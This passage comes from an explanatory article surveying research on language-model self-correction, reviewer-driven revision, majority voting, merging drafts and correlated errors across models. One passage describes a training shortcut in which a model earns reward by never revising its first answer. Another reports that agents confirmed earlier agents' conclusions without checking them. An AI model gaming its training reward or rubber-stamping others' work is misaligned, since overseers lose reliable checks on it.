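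Revision raises accuracy only if the ratio of the repair rate $r$ to the damage rate $d$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of drafts that are right. This follows from the formula for accuracy after a second attempt. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the ratio must exceed 4, so if revision spoils 5% of the right drafts, it must repair more than 20% of the wrong ones.

Each rate depends on both the reviewer and the model that revises. A wrong draft becomes right only if the reviewer rejects it and the revision then finds the right answer. Let $s$ be the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects, and $f$ the share of those that the revision gets right. Let $v$ be the share of right drafts that the reviewer rejects by mistake, and $h$ the share of those that the revision spoils. If the user keeps every accepted draft, then

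$$r = s f \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = v h$$

A reviewer can reject most wrong drafts and few right ones and still not improve accuracy. In an invented example, 80 of 100 drafts are right, and the reviewer rejects 16 of the 20 wrong drafts and 8 of the 80 right ones. If revision fixes 4 of the 16 wrong drafts and spoils 4 of the 8 right ones, accuracy stays at 80%.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

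Early papers reported that models could improve their reasoning by criticising their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of these experiments and found that the gains came from using the known right answers. The earlier procedures stopped revising as soon as the model's answer matched the known one, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

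| Model and questions | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The common-sense questions were multiple-choice. Huang and colleagues think GPT-3.5 did so badly on them because the wrong options look relevant and a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. They tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

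Huang and colleagues also found a task where self-correction helped because the original request was poor. The model had to write text containing a given set of concepts, and the request for feedback described the requirements better than the original request had. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers put the full requirements in the first request, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. A user who keeps correcting the same kind of fault may get better results by rewriting the original request.

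In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly found no reliable evidence that models in general can correct themselves when a prompt is the only source of feedback. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, such as the results of running code, and in models trained for it on a lot of data. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the answer splits into parts that a model can check separately. The survey predates most reasoning models.

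Neither work shows whether models fail to find their mistakes or fail to fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on simple tasks such as sorting words, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly with each other about where the mistakes were on four of the five tasks.

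The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the wrong step. They deleted that step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. This repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Some of that was luck, since restarting from a randomly chosen step repaired 5% to 22%.

The procedure also spoiled some right answers, because a model can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On a task about tracking objects that change hands, the repair rate was 43.9% and the damage rate 6.7%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 87%. The damage rate is a rough estimate, though, because there were only 45 right answers, of which 3 were spoiled.

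### Models and people revising the same answers

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave models and people the same revision task. Each answered a question once, then saw it again with an earlier answer and decided whether to change that answer. In one set of 709 items, MalAlgoQA, each item shows a mathematics question with one answer option marked, and the task is to choose which of four explanations leads to that option. The option may be wrong, so the task is more like following someone's working than solving the problem. In another set, the task was to guess the 1-to-10 rating attached to each of 908 film reviews.

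Each model also answered every question again, ten times without its first answer in the context and ten times with it.

| Model | MalAlgoQA, answer hidden | MalAlgoQA, answer shown | Film rating error, answer hidden | Film rating error, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8% | 74.2% | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7% | 76.2% | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.9% | 1.59 | 2.05 |
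| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 79.2% | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 1.81 | 1.96 |

The rating error is the average squared difference from the true rating, so lower is better. On MalAlgoQA, having the first answer in the context made almost no difference, except that Claude got slightly worse. On the film ratings, it made every model worse. On a third set, about the order of events, Claude improved from 53.0% to 54.8%. The paper's text reports no significant gain for any model, but its table marks this one as significant.

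Some of the harm comes from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead asked the models to change an answer only if they could identify a specific error, the models changed far fewer film ratings. Their accuracy still fell, but by less.

People, 10 to 15 non-expert annotators per task, improved on all three sets. Their average accuracy on MalAlgoQA rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, and their error on the film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. They had more room to improve on the film ratings than most of the models, and even after revising they did worse than four of the five models had at the first attempt. The study didn't have them answer again without seeing the earlier answer, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

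Tao and colleagues argue that the models failed because a draft can't add information about the right answer. But missing information can't explain the difference between people and models, because people also received only the question and an earlier answer, and they improved. A second look can help anyone who didn't use all the information in the question the first time, and the models seem to have made poor use of theirs.

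On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect mistakes. That might not be enough to improve accuracy, because changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong one often produces another wrong answer. By the revision formula, if a third of the changed wrong answers become right, a model with 80% accuracy has to change wrong answers more than 12 times as often as right ones to improve its accuracy. On the film ratings, the models changed wrong answers only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often.

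To test correction by itself, the researchers told each model whether its MalAlgoQA answer was correct, without revealing the right one. All five models revised more accurately with this signal than without it. But Mistral and Llama repaired only about 17% of the answers they were told were wrong. GPT-4o repaired 33.4%, about the same as picking at random among the three remaining explanations (33.3%). Claude repaired 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. Mistral's accuracy with the signal was 77.6%, and it would have been about 83% if the model had kept every right answer and replaced every wrong one at random.

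Fixing mistakes therefore looks harder here than in the PaLM 2 experiment. The tasks and models differ, but so does the help the models got. Tyen and colleagues pointed to the faulty step and removed it from the context, whereas Tao and colleagues only told the model that its answer was wrong. In the contextual-drag experiments, too, labelling a whole draft as wrong often failed to undo its effect.

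The five models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. An appendix gives MalAlgoQA results for two newer ones. Revision still didn't help, but it did little harm, lowering accuracy from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. The appendix has no film ratings for these two models, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

### Criticism that the model ignores

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tracked every rejected answer in a pilot with 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini saw the solution and the reviewer's criticism and revised once.

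| | Gemini as reviewer | gpt-oss-20b as reviewer | Llama-3.1-8B as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| … then repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| … then changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| … then left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| … then spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| … then left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |
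| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

Gemini found the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of its own right answers, far more than gpt-oss-20b did. The 6-point gain with Gemini was not significant in a paired test, while the 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was (p = 0.0005). The two reviewers' final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.238), so the pilot does not show that the outside reviewer gives better final answers.

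Gemini's damage rate was only 3 out of 52 because the revision returned the same answer after 15 of its 18 mistaken rejections. The other three answers all became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong, Gemini would have finished at 43%, well below the 52% it had without review. Someone who measures only the final damage could therefore mistake a bad reviewer for a good one, and discover the problem only after switching to a model that follows criticism more readily. GPT-4o may be such a model, since it usually followed opposing advice in the latitude experiments.

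Tanveer calls this resistance to criticism "revision inertia", but it seems to have been selective. Gemini changed its answer after 32 of the 41 correct rejections (78%) but only 3 of the 18 mistaken ones (17%). In the mistaken cases, it may have reworked the problem and found that the criticism was wrong. However, answers to hard problems also vary more from one attempt to the next, which would produce the same pattern even if Gemini didn't judge the criticism.

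Because of a provider's limits, the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so some mistaken rejections may be due to steps they couldn't see. The software could not read 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and counted them as acceptances, which lowers its counts of both correct and mistaken rejections. The pilot had only one reviewer of each kind, so it can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it came from another model family or because it is better at this kind of mathematics. Gemini never retried the rejected problems without criticism, so some of the repairs might have happened anyway.

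### Training a model to revise

Developers can also train a model to revise its answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate corrections, using pairs of wrong drafts and right solutions. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of old drafts but worse at correcting its own new ones, because its mistakes had changed during training.

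Reinforcement learning on the model's own drafts avoids that problem, but the model can earn its reward for right answers by writing the best first answer it can and never changing it. In training, this works as well as learning to correct mistakes, and it is easier to learn.

The researchers' method, SCoRe, works in two stages. In the first, training rewards a right second answer while keeping the first answers close to what the original model would write, so the model has to improve the second. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

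$$b = \alpha\,(R_2 - R_1)$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The bonus is $\alpha$ when the model corrects a wrong draft, $-\alpha$ when it makes a right draft wrong, and zero when the correctness doesn't change.

The paper reports repairs and damages as shares of all problems. Dividing them by the number of wrong and right drafts gives the rates in the formula:

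| Test | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Mathematics, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| Programming, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| Programming, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction in mathematics by 15.6 points. Before training, revision lowered the model's score by 11.2 points, and afterwards it raised the score by 4.4. About 14 of the 15.6 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. In the programming tests, which used Gemini 1.0 Pro, the trained model also corrected many more of its mistakes.

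Ordinary training on first answers alone scored 61.8% in mathematics on the first attempt, so a user who skipped revision would have been only 2.6 points behind SCoRe. Trained revisions were still worthwhile with a majority vote over 32 answers per problem. Using half of those answers for revisions gained 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for 32 separate attempts. Both models are now old, and the researchers trained only one round of revision.

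More recent work uses similar methods. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then improve it. It first trained on several revisions of the same first attempt, then trained the first attempt and the revision together. The first attempts improved as well. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge solutions. It reports that the models became better at correcting errors in their own reasoning and solved problems with fewer tokens.

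### Checks that a reasoning model has already made

A reasoning model often reaches an answer in its working, then checks it repeatedly before it replies. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often those checks change the answer. They took 3,427 solutions from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and had another model mark every point where a possible answer appeared. More than 90% of the passages between one marked answer and the next left the answer unchanged. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

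All the work after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much the same for checks on intermediate results, with about 85% to 95% of Qwen3-8B's checks only confirming what the model had already written. Both studies also found that models checked more on easier problems.

These percentages can understate the value of checking. If a model's first answer is right 85% of the time, even a perfect check would confirm it 85% of the time. Checking the same right answer five times also adds five confirmations to the count. The gain in accuracy is a better measure, and it is small but above zero.

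Removing the checks gives stronger evidence. Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared, which saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, about as much as the checks had gained. Long and colleagues recorded which kinds of check had found errors and interrupted only those that rarely had. This saved up to 20.3% of the tokens with about the same accuracy, so at least some of the checking was unnecessary.

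Long solutions that check the answer many times are still useful as training data. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first appearance of the answer to the sixth, while keeping the number of training tokens the same. The models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Almost all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

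A reasoning model asked to double-check its answer has probably checked it several times already, and another check of the same kind is likely to confirm the answer whether it is right or wrong. Answers written in a long, crowded context may be an exception, because the models in *Reasoning Shift* checked less in such contexts and benefited from being asked to check again.

### Revising a rejected answer or solving again

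After a rejection, the best option is the one most likely to give a right answer on that kind of rejected question. Tanveer's counts allow a comparison between keeping the answer and revising it. Of the 59 answers that Gemini rejected as a reviewer, 18 (31%) were right as they stood, and 24 (41%) were right after revision. For the 28 answers that gpt-oss-20b rejected, the share rose from 4% to 46%.

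Revision therefore beat keeping the rejected answers in both cases. To beat revision, starting over would have had to solve more than 41% of the same problems in one case and 46% in the other. Gemini solved 52% of all 100 problems, but its success rate on those with rejected answers would probably have been lower, because they are disproportionately hard. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether revising or starting over is better. Starting over takes far fewer tokens, though. Review and revision with gpt-oss-20b used 3,511 per problem, enough for five separate attempts at 668 each.

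When a question has a short answer and the reviewer can only report that something is wrong, solving it again from scratch is the safer choice. The contextual-drag results on science questions support this. The new answer also helps check the reviewer. If it matches the rejected one, the reviewer may have been wrong, and the user should examine the criticism before changing anything.

Revision makes more sense when the reviewer can name the fault and most of the work is sound. If a reviewer flags a date as wrong in a 20-page report, the user can check that date, while rewriting the report could introduce new mistakes. In step-by-step working, the user can delete the faulty step and everything after it, then have the model continue from the last good step, as Tyen and colleagues did. This keeps the good work and removes the error from the context.

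Sometimes it is best to keep the rejected draft. The more often a model's first answers are right, the more precise a reviewer has to be. If the model is highly accurate and the reviewer often rejects good work, an unexplained objection is a poor reason to change the answer.

### Starting over after an answer has changed something

Discarding a draft removes it completely only if the draft was just text. An agent, a model that works through a task with tools, may already have edited files, sent messages or changed a database. Suppose a shop's agent has worked out the wrong original price for the jacket and saved 96 euros in the product database. The mistake stays in the database even if a new conversation starts without it. If the agent is then given a summary that lists the price as corrected, it has little reason to check the database.

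Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents partway through planning tasks, at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong restaurant for one slot in a weekly plan. They restored each of these points exactly, gave the work to GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the history the new model received. They scored each run by the share of the next few unfinished slots, usually including the faulty one, that held the right value at the end.

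| History given to the new model | Slots right at the end |
|---|---|
| Original history, error included | 50% |
| History rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |
| Original history plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original history plus a truthful note about the error, with the right value | 66% |

Models did worse with the rewritten history than with the unedited one, even though the rewritten history contained the right value. If they simply copied values from their context, they should have done better. They may not return to a step that is marked as done, but that can't explain the whole drop, because more of it came from other slots than from the one in the rewritten step.

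The truthful note did well largely because it gave the model the correct answer, which users often don't have. In a separate run, a note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the error but gave no replacement had no clear effect. The message role may also account for some of the difference, since the truthful note was a user message and the false claim was presented as the agent's own action.

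A second experiment varied the real state of the data. The researchers stopped agents just after they had changed a database in an everyday application, such as email, in 65 tasks. They either kept the change or undid it, and separately set the tool's message to report success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to finish the task:

| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
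|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| The change is there | 49% | 38% |

In both rows, the models did better with the true message. False reports of failure also caused duplicate work. In the 40 tasks where the agent had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The failure message stated that no data had changed, which may have made it especially convincing. Pakhomov and colleagues ran the same test on six more models. The truth of the message made a difference for five of them, and the result for GPT-4o mini was unclear.

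The researchers created these mismatches in the database tasks, but in the planning tasks mismatches also arose on their own. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that an agent had declared finished, the plan held a wrong value that a tool message had confirmed as saved. The researchers edited single steps, and did not test a complete restart or the summaries that real products write when a conversation gets too long.

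A user who wants to start over should undo the earlier changes where possible, for example by restoring the files from version control, and then open a new session without the draft. If the changes can't be undone, as with an email already sent, the model in the new session needs a plain list of what the earlier attempt did, including the mistakes. The model should check the current state of the files or database before continuing, because the list may be wrong.

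## Drawing several answers and counting votes

If a model solves the jacket question twice from scratch and gets 100 and 96, the user can't tell which is right, but a third attempt would usually break the tie. Majority voting means drawing several answers separately and taking the most frequent one. Researchers introduced it for language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) notes that voting often improves accuracy but amplifies errors when a model reaches the right answer in only a minority of its attempts.

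### What separate contexts make independent

When each of $n$ draws starts from the question alone, in its own context, the probability of the whole set is a simple product:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x)$$

No answer affects another, so the draws are independent given the question and the model. But they can all repeat the same mistake, because every draw uses the same weights and the same wording. In the jacket example, each new context has the same 35% chance of ending in 96. Opening more contexts shows how common the mistake is but doesn't make it less likely in any one of them.

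The draws also need some randomness. At temperature zero, five draws are close to one draw repeated five times.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose again that each question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If the chance is 60% on every question, a majority of five draws is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

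Now suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but the vote is now slightly less accurate than a single answer.

| Chance of a right answer | One draw | Majority of five | Majority of a great many | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% | 100% | 99% |
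| 90% on half, 30% on half | 60% | 58% | 50% | 92% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the final one, so it raises accuracy from 90% to 99% on the easy questions and lowers it from 30% to 16% on the hard ones.

A correlation can express how much the draws have in common. In the mixed case, two draws on the same randomly chosen question are both right with probability (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.45, compared with 0.6² = 0.36 if they had nothing in common. The correlation between them is the difference divided by the variance of a single draw:

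$$\rho = \frac{0.45 - 0.36}{0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.375$$

The share of right answers among $n$ draws then varies from question to question as much as it would among this many unrelated draws:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.375} = 2$$

Five votes are equivalent to two independent votes. Even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2.7, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. This effective number describes how much the vote share varies, so it doesn't by itself give the accuracy of the vote.

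When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of draws are right and the rest are spread over ten wrong answers, the right answer will usually get the most votes. With enough draws, the vote returns whatever answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore works well when the model's mistakes vary and badly when it keeps making the same mistake.

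### Having a right answer and picking it out

Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one draw is right, and it cannot fall as a user draws more answers. Even for some of the strongest models, it is well above single-answer accuracy. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, counting five attempts instead of one raises the score by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

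Raising coverage takes many more draws as the remaining problems get harder. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it needs 69 draws for an even chance of at least one success, and at 0.1% it needs 693. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses this to explain why repeated sampling levels off once it has solved the easier problems.

A right answer among the draws is also useless unless something picks it out. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the two steps. If $O$ means that at least one draw is right and $S$ that the submitted answer is right, then

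$$P(S) = P(O)\,P(S \mid O)$$

Five cheaper reasoning models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks. Of the 500 sets of three, 457 contained at least one correct program. Asking the model that wrote the programs to choose one produced only 376 correct submissions, mostly because the model often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. The best method was to run each program on the examples in the task description and submit the one that passed the most. This produced 453 correct submissions and cost 12% to 49% less than asking the model to choose.

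The examples are an external signal, which mathematics problems lack. On those problems, a model that chose among three answers, with the first as a fallback, got 186 of 292 right, while a majority vote on the same answers got 182. The difference could be due to chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less.

Asking the model to judge its answers many times has a limit much like that of voting. Buvanesh and colleagues looked at pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and at the probability $q$ that the model scores the wrong one at least as high. They split this error into two parts:

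$$q = q^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second part measures how much the order changes from one judging to the next. More judging reduces this inconsistency. If $q$ is 0.3 for one pair and 0.7 for another, averaging many scores will usually put the first pair in the right order and the second in the wrong order. The researchers tested two small models with 128 answers per problem. As judging increased, the inconsistency fell but the consistent mistakes levelled off, and they estimate that with unlimited judging those mistakes would make up 91% to 99% of the error. Their best method, which scored answers together in random groups of four, was still 14.3 points below coverage on average.

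### How answers lose their independence

A user can save effort by asking for five answers in one reply, but each answer after the first then has the earlier ones in its context:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x') = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x'$ is the question with the request for several answers. The model may repeat its first answer, which inflates the agreement. If asked for five different answers, it may instead avoid repeating a correct one. In both cases, the counts no longer measure how often the model would give each answer if it answered independently each time.

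Showing the model its last attempt has a similar effect. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which Qwen3-14B answered a competition problem eight times with all its earlier answers in view. Its seventh and eighth solutions used the same wrong shortcut in nearly the same words, and both gave 147 instead of the correct 735. The paper also measures how similar solutions are by converting each one into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions, where a score of 1 means the same direction. On programming tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions had an average similarity of 0.88 when drawn separately and 0.96 in a chain where the model saw only its previous attempt.

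Agents that read each other's answers can lose independence even when each has its own context. Suppose three agents answer the jacket question in turn, each reading the answers before its own. If the first writes 96 and the others follow it, the three votes provide little more evidence than one. Song mentions an earlier pilot, not peer reviewed, in which a worker, a verifier and a director handled a task in sequence. The verifier and director could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them.

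Two wrong answers can do more harm than one. In the contextual-drag experiments by Cheng and colleagues, adding a second wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Game of 24 from 43.4% to 25.5%. The effect was less consistent in mathematics, where GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with two wrong drafts than with one on all four sets. Discussion may still help when one agent has a fact or test result that the others lack. To keep the votes meaningful, each agent should commit to an answer before reading the others'.

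### Separate draws or a chain of revisions

Gu and colleagues compared separate draws with chains of up to eight attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, they took a majority vote over the separate draws and the last answer of each chain. On 167 programming tasks, they used tests, some written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose among the separate programs. Separate draws did better than chains for the Qwen, distilled DeepSeek and Gemini models they tested. In the mathematics chains, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than a request to find problems and improve the answer.

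The researchers then tested three explanations for the advantage of separate draws. Voting didn't fully explain it, because a gap remained when they also voted over the answers in a chain. Separate draws also did better with a perfect selector, which always picks a right answer if there is one, so the chains contained a right answer less often. A longer context wasn't the main cause, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming tasks with nothing added to the prompt and 63.2% after 32,000 tokens of unrelated code.

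The remaining explanation is that the models explored less. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote much less reasoning when it could see earlier solutions, eventually averaging under 2,000 tokens per attempt. When the models received error messages from the hidden tests as well as the public ones, chains caught up for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a smaller one. A chain therefore seems to need outside evidence that makes the model abandon its earlier answer.

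This comparison gave both methods the same number of answers, but the separate draws used more tokens because the later attempts in a chain contained less reasoning. That extra computation may explain part of their advantage.

Yang and colleagues measured cost in money instead. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its peak price, on 60 competition mathematics problems, with Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

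| Procedure | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| One answer, a critique and a possible revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Two answers, keeping the first if they differ | 47 | $0.098 |
| Three answers and a majority vote | 50 | $0.144 |
| Three answers, with the model choosing one | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

In one of the two problems gained by revision, the first attempt had returned nothing. When two answers differ, neither has a majority, so the extra problem in the third row doesn't come from voting. The gain from 46 to 52 was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. At this price, one answer from the stronger model was cheaper and more accurate than three from the weaker one. At the off-peak price, which is about half as much, the vote cost $0.072 and was cheaper.

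When a model's actions have lasting effects, a user can't simply draw another answer. On 160 tasks in simulated everyday apps, reviewing the work every two steps lowered the number Flash completed from 78 to 55. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a fixed token budget across separate attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools, and least in environments that keep their state.

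McFadyen and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also let models submit answers repeatedly within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each submission was right. An attempt counted as solved if any submission was right, so the first figure measures coverage. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission from the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. On medical questions, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

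*UniT* (2026) found that refining an image step by step worked better than generating separate images and choosing the best one. On one test, four refined images did as well as ten separate ones. The comparison didn't count the work of choosing the best one. A visible fault in an image may also be easier to name and correct than a fault in a proof.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* compared majority voting with written reasoning on its running-total task. Gemma 3 12B sampled enough short answers, without written working, at each turn to match the token count of one answer with reasoning. Voting helped only slightly, while reasoning helped a lot. This result supports longer reasoning within an attempt more than showing the model its old answers.

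### Merging several drafts

Instead of choosing one draft, a model can read several and write a new answer. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, start with 16 separate solutions. The model then writes 16 new ones, each after reading four randomly chosen solutions from the previous round, and repeats this for several rounds. The final answer is a random pick from the last round. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model:

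| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Puzzle games | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.9% | 27.2% | 53.9% | 41.9% |
| Ten rounds of revising one answer | 53.3% | 39.2% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | 65.2% | 48.2% |
| One merge of four drafts | 56.5% | 36.2% | 65.2% | 45.9% |
| Repeated merging | 73.2% | 47.6% | 69.0% | 47.4% |

The researchers compared majority voting with repeated merging, allowing each about 160 generated answers per question. Merging did better on every test except SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. However, the model had to read four drafts before writing each merged answer, so the two methods did not use the same number of tokens. Revising one answer took only about ten generations, yet it beat majority voting on HMMT. This result differs from the pattern in Gu and colleagues and suggests that a model not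 trained to reason at length can benefit from revising its answer.

Merging makes the drafts more alike. Over the rounds, the accuracy of a single draft rose towards the group's coverage. Coverage stayed fairly steady in mathematics and fell by 6% to 8% in programming. More rounds mostly spread good solutions that the group already had.

A model that merges drafts also gets another chance to solve the problem, so Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, asked whether the drafts help at all. Farmanfarmaian used the same small model on 60 problems from AIME and HMMT and sorted sets of four drafts by how many were right.

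| Right drafts among the four | Merge the drafts | Fresh solve | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every draft was wrong, the model did better without them. Its merged answers averaged 1,737 tokens, compared with 8,310 when it solved the problem from scratch, so it seems to have done much less work when it had drafts. The wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because drafts from unrelated problems also lowered accuracy.

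When at least two drafts were right, merging them beat a fresh solve. Voting scored higher than merging, though not significantly, and needed no further generation. Merging looks most useful when only one draft is right, because a vote can rarely find it, but even then its advantage over a fresh solve did not pass the paper's significance test. The model can in principle combine pieces of different drafts. In an artificial task where two wrong drafts each held half of the answer, it succeeded 76.7% of the time with the drafts and never without them. It is unclear how often this happens on real problems.

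A user doesn't know how many drafts are right, and this table doesn't show how common each case is. For questions with short answers, voting first is a sensible compromise, because merging adds little when most drafts agree. When the drafts disagree widely, merging may recover a right answer that the vote would miss. Training can also improve merging. *SPIRAL* (2026) trained a model jointly to produce drafts and combine them, and the model gained much more from repeated merging than from voting, given the same number of separate drafts.

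### Errors that different models share

Using several models removes the problem of identical weights, but the models may still make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers to multiple-choice tests were correlated across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a larger scale. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options.

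Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, because good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Tempting wrong options would also raise the agreement rate above 33%, even if the models had no connection to each other.

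The 60% doesn't show how often two models fail on the same questions, which can matter more. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and share a wrong option in 60% of their joint failures. If they fail independently, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and an answer they agree on is right 96% of the time. If both are wrong on 15% of questions, an agreed answer is right only 89% of the time:

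$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.6} \approx 0.89$$

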